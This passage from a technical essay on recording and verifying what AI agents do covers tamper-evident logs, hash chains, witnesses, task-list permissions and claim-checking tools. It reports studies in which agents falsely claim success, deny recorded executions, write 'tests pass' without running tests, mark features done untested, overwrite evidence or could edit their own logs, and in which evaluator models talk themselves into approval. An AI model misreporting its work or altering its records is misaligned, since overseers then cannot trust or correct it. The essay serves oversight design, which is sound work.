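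Inspecting the folder afterwards would not have been a reliable substitute. Agents had deleted the marker by the end of six trials and overwritten it in four, including one where GPT-5.6-luna replaced it with a summary of its task. In a trial where the planted code never ran, the agent saved its own report at the marker's location, so a program that checked only for a file there would have raised a false alarm. A history of changes, kept where the agent's later clean-up could not erase it, distinguished these cases.

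The study also shows that opening a file is weak evidence that an agent understood it. In 80 trials, agents displayed the planted file before it had run, and in 59 of those the code then ran. Agents explicitly recognised the shadowing before any execution in only 29 of the 90 trials. Some may have understood more than they wrote, because models differ in how much of their reasoning they show. But a log entry for opening the file would have been accurate in all 80 trials, and a reader could have learned almost nothing from it about whether the agent had understood the danger.

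These rates may not hold elsewhere, because Yang, Lu and colleagues used a single harness, an offline machine with few libraries installed and six trials per model, and the agents may have guessed they were being tested. The argument for recording effects doesn't depend on the exact rates, since even one case of an agent denying 19 recorded executions shows that an agent's report can't replace the monitor.

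The monitor in this study recorded changes to files, so it would have missed code that only read a password or sent data over a network. A designer has to decide which effects matter for the task, such as database changes, network connections or the version of a live service. The log can also be far longer than the list of commands, because an ordinary test run may create many temporary files. To keep the log usable, the designer can show the reader only the changes to files that no command named. In the constructed session, this would hide the edits to the eight callers and make an unexpected change to a configuration file stand out.

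### Checking the outcome

A list of actions and effects can be accurate and complete while the task remains undone. One developer ran a browser agent 160 times, with two models attempting four tasks 20 times each, and had the harness test the agent's final claims. The developer set a success condition for each task beforehand and never showed it to the agent. After the agent stopped, a program checked the page against that condition. In 91 runs, the agent reported success although the page failed the check. The agent never reported failure in any of the 160 runs, though five reached the step limit without any conclusion.

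A login task from the same project, run with Llama-3.3-70B, shows what the check adds. The agent typed a username and password and clicked the login button. A "Logout" link appeared, and the agent correctly inferred that it had logged in. It then clicked that link and reported success, citing the presence of a "Login" link. An action log would contain two typed entries and two clicks, all of which worked as intended. The check required a "Logout" link on the final page, and the missing link revealed that the agent had logged itself out.

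This is one person's work, which nobody else has replicated, and it deserves less weight than the module-shadowing study. The developer found five measurement errors in the harness, which he or she wrote alone, including a script that could only confirm the expected pattern. The provider has since withdrawn the Llama model, so nobody can repeat that part. Results also varied by task. Both main models passed the login task every time, but on a task that involved deleting items until one remained, one made 12 false reports in 20 runs and the other made two. Agents can also notice their failures. When the developer deliberately ended the login session partway through, one model reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. The rates are therefore weak evidence about other agents, particularly since neither main model was among the strongest of 2026, but the method would work with any of them.

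In the constructed example, the developer could require, before the session, that all tests pass on the delivered version and that a search of the code find no caller still using the function in the old way. The harness would check both conditions after the agent finished, using its own copy of the tests so that the agent could not pass by deleting failing ones. The search would find the four remaining callers regardless of what the agent wrote in its note.

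A condition covers only what someone thought of in advance, though. If no test logs a user out, a version that still contains the cached function could meet both conditions, and the harness would report success even though logout was broken. The developer would learn of the problem only from the agent's remark that the cached version "broke logout", which the harness could not have written.

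## Controlling who can add to and change the record

Even if a harness records every tool call correctly, the log can end up false if the agent can edit it afterwards. In the constructed session, the agent would only have to replace its search of the test files with an invented test run for the log to support "tests pass". An agent could also damage the record without intending to deceive anyone. When tidying its working folder before finishing, it might delete the log along with other files it doesn't recognise. Designers can keep the log where the agent has no access and make later changes detectable.

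### Storing the log outside the agent's environment

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, keeps the log outside the sandbox where the agent's code runs. As Anthropic describes it, the harness adds each event by calling `emitEvent`. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The functions Anthropic names can add or read events but can't edit or delete them.

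An earlier version ran the harness, the sandbox and the log together in one container (an isolated environment on a server), so a session was lost if its container failed. Anthropic gives reliability, debugging and security as the reasons for separating them, not misreporting. But the separation also means that a script the agent writes, or a careless clean-up command, runs in a place that doesn't contain the log.

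This protection depends on keeping passwords where the agent can't read them. In the earlier version, the agent's code ran in the same place as the access tokens for other services, so a malicious instruction hidden in a file could expose them just by getting the agent to read them. Now a separate program fetches the credentials from a vault and calls many of those services for the agent. The log needs the same precaution. If a designer moves the log to another server but leaves that server's password in a setting the agent can read, the agent can still change the log.

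Permissions restrict the agent but not the people who run the system. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) points out that an agent's operator usually writes the logs and can also edit them, although an auditor may be checking the operator's own conduct. Such an auditor needs a way to detect changes without trusting whoever stores the log.

### Chaining the entries with hashes

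A harness can store a file's hash to show whether the file has changed, and hashes can protect the log in the same way. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns data of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. If H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end, then:

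`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || entry_i)`

The first entry uses an agreed starting value for `h_0`. Suppose a log has three entries and someone later changes the second. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edited `billing.py` | 3fa2… | Edited `billing.py` | 3fa2… |
| 2 | Searched the test files | 91c7… | Ran all tests, passed | d05e… |
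| 3 | Removed the cached function | 6be8… | Removed the cached function | 27f4… |

The text of entry 3 is the same in both versions, but its hash differs because it is calculated partly from the hash of entry 2. Anyone who kept the original final hash, 6be8…, can recompute the chain and see that something earlier in the record has changed.

However, the person who edited entry 2 could also recompute and save the later hashes. The file would then be consistent, and a reader with no other copy of the final hash would find nothing wrong. A chain therefore needs something the editor cannot recompute.

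One option is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. In Sahu's format, each entry after the first contains the hash of the previous line, and its signature covers that hash and the entry's main contents. In the proposal's test, someone changes "alice" to "mallory" in the first of two entries, and a correct checking program must report a failed signature on the first line and a broken link on the second. To hide the change, that person would need the secret key to sign both lines again.

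The protection depends heavily on who holds that key. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes optional signatures made with the agent's own key. If the agent's code can read the key, the agent can rewrite its history and sign the result. Sahu gives the key to the software that enforces rules on the agent's actions, which is safer for this purpose. But that software runs alongside the agent, and any code that gains its privileges could still sign a log of invented events.

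Both documents are Internet-Drafts, working proposals that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that develops internet standards. Neither is an adopted standard, and Sharif's expired on 29 September 2026. Sahu cites seven other drafts on records of agent actions and acknowledges that chaining and signing such records is not new.

The proposals also differ in how they hash records, which would prevent one checker from reading both formats. Sahu hashes the exact bytes of the previous line, so adding a single space breaks the chain. Sharif converts each record to a standard layout before hashing it, which tolerates reformatting but requires every program to do the conversion identically.

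Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. Sharif reports that converting, hashing and signing each record takes about 2 milliseconds in total, a negligible delay for an agent that waits for a language model before each action.

### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

A chain is awkward for checking a single entry, because the reader needs that entry and every later one up to a hash they already trust. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The program hashes each entry, then hashes those results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. With four entries, where `a_i` is the hash of entry i:

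`root = H( H(a_1 || a_2) || H(a_3 || a_4) )`

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log's keeper supplies the entry, the hash `a_4`, and the combined hash of `a_1` and `a_2`. The reader hashes entry 3, combines that hash with `a_4`, combines the result with the hash of `a_1` and `a_2`, and compares the final hash with the root. The keeper doesn't have to disclose the text of the other entries.

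Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A million is about 2^20, so a proof for one entry in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The keeper can also give a similarly short proof that a later version of the log begins with all the entries of an earlier version, in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on both kinds of proof.

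These proofs are useful only if the reader got the root from someone other than the log's keeper. Otherwise, the keeper could change an entry, rebuild the tree and hand over the new root, or show different versions of the log to different readers. An outside witness prevents this by storing checkpoints, which record the number of entries and the root at a given moment. The witness refuses to sign a new checkpoint unless the keeper proves that entries have only been added since the last one.

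Checkpoints also work for a simple chain, with the latest hash in place of the root. The witness then needs the new entries or their hashes to confirm that entries have only been added to the log. Sahu suggests that a checkpoint include at least the chain's identity, the number of records and the latest hash. An independent party, a timestamping service or a public ledger could then confirm it. A small team could have the harness post checkpoints to a separate account that neither the agent nor the log's administrator can edit.

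The witness's copy can be used to check entries only up to the last checkpoint. If the harness posts a checkpoint every 20 entries, someone can delete the last 15 entries of a 55-entry log without contradicting that copy. Sharif's format ends each session with a record that gives the number of entries and a combined hash. A crashed session never writes that record, so monitoring software adds a substitute marking the session as crashed. Someone who deletes the end of a log can make it look like one of these crashes, which is a good reason to post checkpoints during a session as well as at its end.

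### What an intact log leaves open

A valid hash chain with a witness shows that nobody has changed the entries since the last checkpoint, but not that they were true when written. The misleading reports in OverclaimBench were all false or incomplete when the agents wrote them, so hashes would not have prevented any of them.

A valid chain also doesn't show that the log is complete, because an action that the harness failed to record leaves no gap in the hashes. Sahu warns against treating an unaltered log as a full account of what an agent did. The times in the log come only from the signer's clock. An outside timestamp can show that an entry existed by a certain time, but not that the action happened at the time recorded.

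A signature identifies the key used but doesn't prove who used it. Sahu notes that the signer fills in the fields naming the agent and the user, so without an outside identity check, those fields are only the signer's assertion. If a main agent and its subagents all act through one signer, readers have to rely on those fields to tell which of them ran a command.

Subagents are also a problem because a chain allows only one writer at a time. If two subagents add entries at the same moment, both entries link to the same predecessor and the chain splits. Sahu gives each signer a separate log. Sharif gives each parallel line of work its own session, and the parent's log records which session the parent started.

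A team that checks its own agents probably gains more from a log the agents can't write to than from any of this cryptography. Hash chains and witnesses become worthwhile when the reader has reason to distrust the people who store the log, as an outside auditor or a customer might.

### Permissions for notes and status files

The agent has to be able to write notes and memories, so the designer can't lock it out of them. The designer can instead decide, for each kind of entry, who may propose, write, change and delete it. This is one reasonable arrangement.

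| Entry | Who may propose it | Who writes it | Who may change it | Who may delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call and result | Agent, by making the call | Harness | Nobody | Privacy officer, leaving a marker |
| Task and its test | Developer or planning agent | Developer | Developer, keeping the old version | Developer, keeping the old version |
| Task status | Agent, by requesting a check | Harness, from the result | Harness, after another check | Nobody |
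| Progress note | Agent | Agent | Nobody, but a later note can supersede it | Privacy officer, leaving a marker |
| Lesson for later sessions | Any agent | Harness, with the label "unverified" | Reviewer, by confirming or superseding it | Reviewer, leaving a marker |
| Guide to the code | Any agent | Any agent | Any agent, keeping the old version | Developer |

A task's status has the strictest rules because people and programs act on it directly. A guide to the code needs looser rules because it must change whenever the code does. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk based on their work at Anthropic, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe a handoff with a similar division. It includes a timestamped log of what the agent tried and whether it worked, and a project description that agents keep up to date.

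### Task lists that the agent can only tick off

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a task list with restricted editing. Anthropic had agents build web applications over many sessions, each starting with no memory of the previous ones. Anthropic reports that in some later sessions, the agent saw the progress from earlier sessions and declared the whole job done.

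To prevent this, the first session expanded the user's request into a list of features, more than 200 for a copy of the claude.ai website. Each feature had a description, steps for testing it, and a `passes` field that started as false. Later sessions worked through the list. The list gives the total that the note about the 12 callers lacked, because any reader can count the features that have not yet passed.

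According to a guide by JR Academy, agents could change only the `passes` field and could not remove or edit the tests. Balic argues for such a rule in *Feature List as Immutable Contract* because agents sometimes delete or weaken a failing test instead of fixing the code.

Anthropic's system stated this rule in the prompt but did not enforce it through permissions. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of the same work, quotes the line "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests" from the prompt. Anthropic also stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to alter it improperly than a list in ordinary text. Prabaker and Wilson acknowledge in their talk that the format does not prevent destructive edits. To enforce the rule, a designer could store the list outside the sandbox and give the agent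 a tool that accepts only a task's identifier and a new value for `passes`. The agent could then read every task but not delete any.

Even with this protection, the agent can change `passes` to true without testing anything. ZenML reports that Claude tended to mark features complete after limited tests, without noticing that the features did not work for a user. Anthropic told it to test each feature through a browser, as a person would, and found that this helped. But the browser tool could not show the agent some pop-up messages, and features that used those messages had more bugs.

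In a harness design from a WalkingLabs course, the agent cannot set a task's status. Each task includes a command that tests it. When the agent thinks it has finished, it submits a request, and the harness runs the command and decides whether the task passes. In the constructed session, the harness would run the tests when the agent asked to have them marked as passed. The agent could still write "tests pass" in its note, but the status field would show the real result.

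Such a gate can fail if the agent has permission to change the task states or if the test passes broken work. The WalkingLabs course tells the agent not to change the states in the task list itself, but if the agent can write to the file, this again relies on it to obey. A sample in the course uses `jq`, a program for reading JSON, to compare part of a server's reply with the number 201. By default, `jq` exits with code zero even when the comparison is false, so a harness that checked only the exit code could pass a broken feature. If the agent writes the command, it can also write one that always succeeds.

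Some goals, such as a pleasant design, can't be tested by running a command. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), a second agent operates the finished application and scores it against agreed criteria. If any score falls below its threshold, that stage of the work fails. Anthropic found that early evaluators identified real problems in the work, then produced reasons to approve it anyway. The record should therefore show whether a test or a model set the status, because readers have less reason to rely on a model's approval than on a test result.

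It is unclear how much any of these restrictions reduces false reports. ZenML notes that Anthropic's account of the task list contains no quantitative measures of success. The argument for letting only a test set a task's status does not depend on such measurements, because an agent without write access cannot set a false status. Measurements would show how often agents had been setting false statuses and how much work is delayed when the tests are wrong.

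Restrictions cause problems when the list is wrong. Prabaker and Wilson say that Anthropic's early lists could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. An agent that finds such a mistake needs a way to propose a change, and someone with permission to make the change has to respond before the agent wastes hours on the original plan.

### Corrections that keep the earlier entry

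If a correction to a note overwrites the old text, a reader can't tell whether it fixed an error or removed something useful. A system can instead keep the old entry and add a new one that names the entry it supersedes.

| Entry | Written by | Supersedes | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Session 1 | None | 8 of 12 callers updated, tests not run |
| 15 | Session 2 | 14 | Callers updated |
| 16 | Session 3 | 15 | 12 of 12 callers updated, tests passed in call 31 |

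Session 2 did no further work on the callers and only shortened the note. If it had overwritten entry 14, session 3 would have found nothing to suggest that four callers remained. Because entry 14 was still available, session 3 could discover the omission, but only if it read that entry. Many systems would show just the latest entry to save space. A safer rule is to show both versions until a check confirms the newer one.

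Lessons for later sessions are harder to manage. A gate that admitted only claims with evidence in the log would keep out unproven guesses, but it would also keep out the useful remark about logout. Labelling such an entry "unverified" lets a successor read it and decide whether to test it. However, some wrong guesses will remain in the memory, and a busy successor may ignore the label.

Lessons can also go out of date. A warning about one version of a file may be wrong after someone rewrites the file. The harness can store the file's hash with the lesson and flag the lesson when the hash changes. A flagged lesson may still be correct, but someone should check it again.

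### Removing an error from the history

Deleting the account of an old mistake doesn't undo its effects, but there are reasonable arguments for doing it. Earlier research found that models perform worse once their context contains their own errors, and that larger models have the same problem. A summary that leaves out a failed attempt is also shorter.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when an agent's history doesn't match the actual state of the work. They stopped agents partway through a task, saved the exact state of the work, edited the history, and had another model continue.

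In the main experiment, the agents had to fill a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each slot. In each of 319 saved states, the agent had already entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from every state with four different versions of the history, all of which left the wrong value in the grid. The researchers measured what share of the next slots that needed a correct value, usually three, the continuing model got right.

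| Version of the history | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original, including the error | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Agent's action rewritten as if it had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The rewritten history did more harm than the original error, even though it showed the successor the correct value. Successors may have used the history as a list of finished work and not returned to a slot that it presented as correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss came from other slots. By contrast, about three-quarters of the truthful note's benefit came from the slot that the note named.

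A second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications. The researchers stopped each agent just after it changed a database, then varied whether the database contained the change and whether the history recorded it as successful. The percentages are the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete.

| Result shown in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
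|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

Successors did better when the history matched the database. A false report of success lowered completion by 16.9 percentage points compared with a truthful report of failure. Successors repeated the request in 52.7% of continuations after a false success, compared with 10.4% when the change was in the database, so they did not always accept the false report. False reports of failure led to duplicate changes. In tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again 51.3% of the time after a false failure and 3.8% after a truthful success.

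Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the AppWorld experiment with six more models, for a total of eight. In six of the eight, the effect of reporting success clearly depended on whether the database contained the change.

These results support keeping a mistake visible until someone has repaired its effects, but they don't show that append-only notes are always better. The researchers did not test an honest correction written over the old text, or the programs that summarise histories in ordinary use. The helpful note came as a user's message, while the false value appeared in the agent's own action, and models may treat those sources differently. The note also gave the correct answer, which whoever maintains the history may not know. In a separate test, a note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect.

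A history and the work can still disagree when nobody has edited either one. The saved grids came from a larger set of 1,350 runs. Agents declared the task done in 1,074 of them, and in 393 of those the grid contained a wrong value that a tool result had confirmed the agent set. The log accurately recorded the agent's action in those cases.

This suggests that session 2 should have either updated the remaining four callers or left the number in the note. Shortening the note to "callers updated" removed the problem from the history without fixing it in the code, much like the rewritten action in the grid experiment.

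### Deleting private data

Permanent records are a problem when they contain data that someone has a right to have removed. Tool results may include customers' names, messages or passwords, and Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to erasure. In a hash chain, deleting an entry breaks the link to the next one.

Sharif proposes replacing the entry with a marker called a tombstone, which keeps the entry's identifier, time and links but removes its contents. The tombstone also stores the original entry's hash so that a checking program can accept the broken link. However, anyone allowed to create tombstones could use one to remove a failed test run. The draft keeps the entry's original signature, but it no longer matches the new contents, so it cannot show that the deletion was legitimate. A designer could require a second person to sign each deletion and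 give a reason.

It is better to keep private data out of the chain from the start. Sahu recommends recording identifiers and hashes instead of messages or file contents. Sharif goes further and forbids raw inputs and outputs, including the details of a tool call. In the constructed session, such a log would show that the agent had used the shell but not whether it had run the tests or searched for a name. A reader could hash a suspected command and compare the result with the recorded hash, but could not read the command from the log.

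Hashes don't fully protect privacy, because someone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. A designer can prevent this by adding a long random value to each piece of data before hashing it. The log keeps only the hash, while a separate store with restricted access holds the data and the random value. Deleting both from that store leaves the chain intact and makes guessing impractical. After the deletion, the log would still show that a tool call took place, but nobody could use it to check what the agent claimed about the contents.

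## Separating evidence from narrative in the notes

The note in the constructed example, "All callers updated; tests pass. Dropped the cached version because it broke logout", makes four claims in the same tone. A program could have filled in the first three correctly from the log and the code, but only the agent could have explained why it removed the cached version. A designer can divide the note into two kinds of field. An evidence field holds either a value that a program fills in or a pointer to a log entry that a program can look up. In a narrative field, the model writes freely, giving reasons, doubts or advice, and the text is labeled as the model's own account.

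### The same note in two parts

The table below shows how the note might look when divided this way. The file names and the last three entries are invented. An agent might write entries like those three if the form asked for them.

| Field | Content | Filled by |
|---|---|---|
| Changed files | `users.py` and 8 files that call `get_user` | Harness, from file hashes |
| Callers of `get_user` | 12 found, 8 edited. Not edited: `export.py`, `invoice.py`, `admin.py`, `sync.py` | Harness, from the log and a search of all the code |
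| Last test command and result | No test command in this session | Harness, from the log |
| Removed code | Cached version of `get_user` (call 44) | Harness, from the edit |
| Open items | 4 callers to update, tests to run | Harness, from the task list and the fields above |
| Agent's account: reason | "Dropped the cached version because it broke logout." | Agent |
| Agent's account: rejected approach | "Clearing the cache at logout. Too many places to change." | Agent |
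| Agent's account: doubts | "I don't know whether anything relied on the cache for speed." | Agent |
| Agent's account: next step | "Try logging out before restoring any caching." | Agent |

The agent can still write "all callers updated" in one of its own fields, but the count a few lines above contradicts it. This protection disappears if a later program copies only the agent's account into a summary. The divided note is also several times as long as the original 13 words, which adds up for a successor with many notes to read.

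The narrative fields hold information that no program could supply. Smyth and colleagues describe a release check in which Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read about 100 files in full, choosing those with the most risk to money and permissions, and had only searched the rest for specific problems. A program could have listed the 54 files that the agent never opened, but it could not have explained why the agent chose the ones it read in full.

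### Evidence fields that mislead

Text written by a program can also mislead. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes an AI research assistant that searched a historical archive. One search tool returned at most 20 results and introduced them with "Found 20 document(s)", even for the year 1920, which had 4,772 matches. The limit was not visible to the agent or to a second model that checked the agent's answer against the tool's output.

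Jeffries gave three models the same search results, once with the misleading wording and once with wording that stated what the tool had left out. The clearer wording reduced unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points for three of the four kinds of defect he tested. He also showed three checking models a fixed set of 30 false answers on those three kinds. They accepted the answers in all 90 checks with the misleading wording and rejected them in all 90 with the clearer wording.

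Labels did little to fix the fourth defect. Agents still confused two sets of identification numbers in 94% of answers after the output named the numbering system. The results come from one archive. The clearer wording also sometimes included instructions as well as facts, so the facts alone may have had a smaller effect.

An evidence field should therefore state what the program searched and whether it stopped early. If the harness in the constructed example had stopped after finding ten callers, the field would have read "8 of 10" and left out two of the four that remained. "No test command in this session" is better than "no tests", which could mean the project has none.

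### Checking a claim step by step

Many notes will remain plain text, and even a note that separates evidence from narrative contains claims that a developer may want to check. Checking them takes five steps: split the text into claims, classify each one, attach a pointer to a log entry, confirm that the entry exists, and decide whether it supports the claim.

Splitting a note into separate claims can change what the agent wrote. "Dropped the cached version because it broke logout" contains an action and a reason, and the checker can confirm only the action from the log. If the agent wrote "this should fix logout", a splitter that drops "should" turns a guess into a false statement. If the agent uses a vague verb such as "cross-checked", the checker should either ask it to name the action or mark the claim as unclear.

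The kind of claim determines what evidence it needs.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "Dropped the cached version" | The edit that removed it | A message announcing the edit |
| Non-action | "I didn't change any tests" | Hashes of all the test files, before and after | A search of part of the log that finds no such edit |
| Outcome | "Tests pass" | A test run on the delivered version, with its result | The edit that was meant to make them pass |
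| Reason | "It broke logout" | A failed logout with the cached version in place | An earlier message giving the same reason |

A checker needs a complete log to confirm that something did not happen. The verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) accepts a claim that an agent never used a tool only after searching every recorded tool call. For a claim that no tests changed, file hashes are better evidence than the list of commands, because a script can change files that no command names.

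A note that claims an outcome should point to the action that verified the outcome, not the one that attempted it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the shared repository and reported "Done." The user had asked it to update an existing pull request, but that pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's separate copy of the repository, so the push did not update it. A pointer to the push would still have led to a command that succeeded. After the user objected, the agent pushed to the right place and confirmed that the pull request contained the new commit. The original report should have pointed to a check like that one.

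If no evidence exists for a reason, the checker should label the claim "unverified" and leave it in the note.

Reviewers who are short of time can reasonably check claims of completion first. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but such admissions may need less checking than claims of completion.

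The agent can attach the pointers as it writes, or another program can add them afterwards. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to answer questions about images and to write a pointer with every sentence. Each pointer identifies a tool call, the relevant part of its result and how the sentence relates to that part: quotation, compression or inference. The checker should then test whether a quotation matches the source, a compression summarises it fairly or an inference follows from it.

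A program can confirm that a pointer leads to a real entry by looking up the session and the call and comparing the stored hash. Deciding whether the entry supports the claim usually requires judgement, except when the claim is one a program can test, such as that one event came before another.

The result of checking a claim needs more than two possible values. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 claims they collected, because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose verdicts such as "supported", "unsupported", "contradicted" and "needs human review". They would store each verdict as a separate entry in an append-only log, so a later verdict can overturn an earlier one without erasing it.

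### Binding a claim to its evidence

A pointer such as "call 31" is ambiguous if several sessions each have a call 31. Someone could also take a pointer to a genuine test run from one note and attach it to a claim in another. The log entry would be real, but it would not be evidence for that claim.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this problem for agents that answer questions from documents. For each claim, their system creates a receipt that records where the claim appears in the agent's answer, which passage supports it, what the agent did up to that point, and which version of the source it read. It then combines these into one hash. In simplified form, with the same notation as for the hash chain:

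`receipt hash = H( log || claim || position of claim || evidence || source version )`

A program can recompute this hash from the stored records to detect a substitution. Hu and colleagues made 1,280 substitutions, such as replacing a claim's evidence with a passage from elsewhere, and the system detected 1,275. They also tested a simpler arrangement that stored a citation and a log without linking them. It detected 18% of the cases in which they moved a claim, compared with 99% for the full receipts. Adding a shared session identifier to the simpler arrangement raised its rate to 23%.

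Hu and colleagues deliberately separate the integrity of a receipt from the question of support. They changed hashes, quotations, the order of events and other parts of valid receipts in 144 trials, and the system rejected every altered receipt. It also accepted all 16 claims that they had written to resemble a source that did not support them, because its basic test of support only compares words. The test accepts a claim if the source contains it outright or if enough of the words match:

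`(words the claim shares with the source) / (words in the claim) ≥ 0.5`

The constructed example shows how weak this check is. One of the two words in "Tests pass" appears in the agent's search command, `grep -n get_user tests/test_auth.py`, so the claim scores 1/2 and passes. The developer could then have a valid receipt that binds the false claim to that command.

A stricter rule that looks for conflicts between claim and source did better. On 384 human-judged pairs of claims and passages, it accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims, compared with 32.3% for word matching. On kinds of error that the researchers had held back from its development, it accepted 9.4%, compared with 12.5% for a judge model. Creating and checking a receipt took about 2 milliseconds, so binding is fast enough to use routinely. However, the system relies on an honest recorder, and its main test used document titles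 as claims. The results are therefore better evidence about detecting substitutions than about checking a programmer's handoff note.

### Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Sanayei and colleagues focus on whether the evidence supports each claim. Their system, Sauron, grades an agent's work against a list of criteria, but a designer could apply the same method to the claims in a note. One model examines the log and the final state of the files. To use a fact, it must submit a claim, a type of evidence and a location. A program then retrieves the original material from that location. If the claim is exact, the program compares the values itself. Otherwise, it sends only the claim and the retrieved material to a separate model call, which judges whether the material fully supports the claim.

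In one example, an agent replies that it has updated a report on household spending. The saved report gives a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases, while the account data in the log gives $1,832.48. A checker would have to read both to find the error. Evidence for a claim about "all" or "every" item must also cover the whole set. For example, eight genuine edits would not establish that all 12 callers were up to date.

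Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron's verdicts with people's on 2,586 criteria from 100 sessions in which an agent worked as a personal assistant. Sauron's F1 score for finding unmet criteria was 0.96, and the strongest alternative scored 0.92. Running Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $3 per session. They then altered recorded sessions, for example by removing a successful tool call or adding a claim about an action that never happened. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the unaltered versions. Two other verifiers that were given the entire log detected 74% and 84% of the faults and raised more false alarms, so access to the log alone was not enough.

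Most of Sauron's accuracy seems to come from the evidence it examines. When the researchers removed its access to the log, its F1 score fell by 0.15 on a smaller test set. Removing the separate support check lowered the score by only 0.03 and cut the cost by a third. A small team might reasonably start by comparing the log with the final files and reserve the support check's extra model calls for important claims.

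These results come from one agent model, and Sanayei and colleagues designed both the verifier and the faults. They caution that agent-written text could mislead the model-based checks and that they have not tested Sauron against agents trained to exploit it. Many of Sauron's errors came from ambiguous wording. Of its 65 disagreements with people, 48 arose because it interpreted a criterion more strictly than they did.

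The isolated support check has another weakness, which is that a model that sees only a tool's output cannot detect what the tool left out. Jeffries had checking models judge 46 false answers that agents had written from misleading outputs. The models accepted 96% as supported when given only the output, and still accepted 61% when also given the missing facts. They rejected every answer only when they had those facts and were asked whether the answer was correct. A checker for handoff notes should therefore see the current state of the work and be asked about correctness as well as support.

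Specific instructions also appear to help models detect misreports. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. They then built a detector on GPT-6 Astra, with guidance based on the kinds of misreport they had found earlier. It identified 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. When they gave the same model a one-sentence request, those figures were 59.7% and 78.8%. The same team wrote the guidance and annotated the test reports, which may have made the task easier for the detector.

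In one false alarm, an agent reported that the command `npm install` had created a file that records package versions. The detector flagged the report because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. But the file had been absent beforehand, the command had succeeded, and `npm install` normally creates that file. Requiring a separate confirmation for every such effect would add a lot of work and make the log harder to read.

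### Showing the links to a reviewer

Even after a program has attached pointers, a developer may struggle to see how 60 tool calls relate to four claims. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a session as a three-layer graph. The lowest layer contains trace records, such as messages, tool calls and results, which a program extracts from the transcript. The program also marks parts of the transcript that are missing or that it doesn't recognise.

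A model builds the two layers above the trace records. It first groups the records into evidence nodes, each representing one piece of work or an object such as a file or plot. It then groups the evidence nodes into workflow nodes, each representing a phase such as inspecting, editing or testing. Arrows with labels such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports" connect the nodes. A reviewer can start with the agent's conclusion and follow the arrows back to the original records.

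For someone writing a note format, the most useful part of the design is the separation between captured records and inferred structure. In the constructed example, the search of the test files is a captured fact. An arrow marking that search as a check of the edits would be a model's interpretation, and a wrong one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these interpretations can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. A note that includes pointers chosen by a model should likewise mark them as interpretations.

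The evidence for LEDGER consists of two case studies, one analysing air-quality data and one adding a function to a software library. In the library session, the agent's first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handled missing input, added a safeguard and ran another test. In its final message, the agent reported one passing run, while the graph showed which run had tested which behaviour. The example illustrates what a reviewer could learn from the graph, but Kim and colleagues do not report measuring whether reviewers find more errors or work faster with it.

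### How the fields can go wrong

The most common problem may be a real citation that doesn't support the claim. Yang and colleagues examined 339 unfaithful claims that agents had admitted after users challenged them. In 28, the agent had credited evidence or work to the wrong source, object or version. In 56, it had treated a real edit or an intermediate check as proof that something worked. One agent ran a 19-millisecond test of a plugin with a simulated client and told the user that the plugin would start without hanging. A citation of that test would have passed every mechanical check, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

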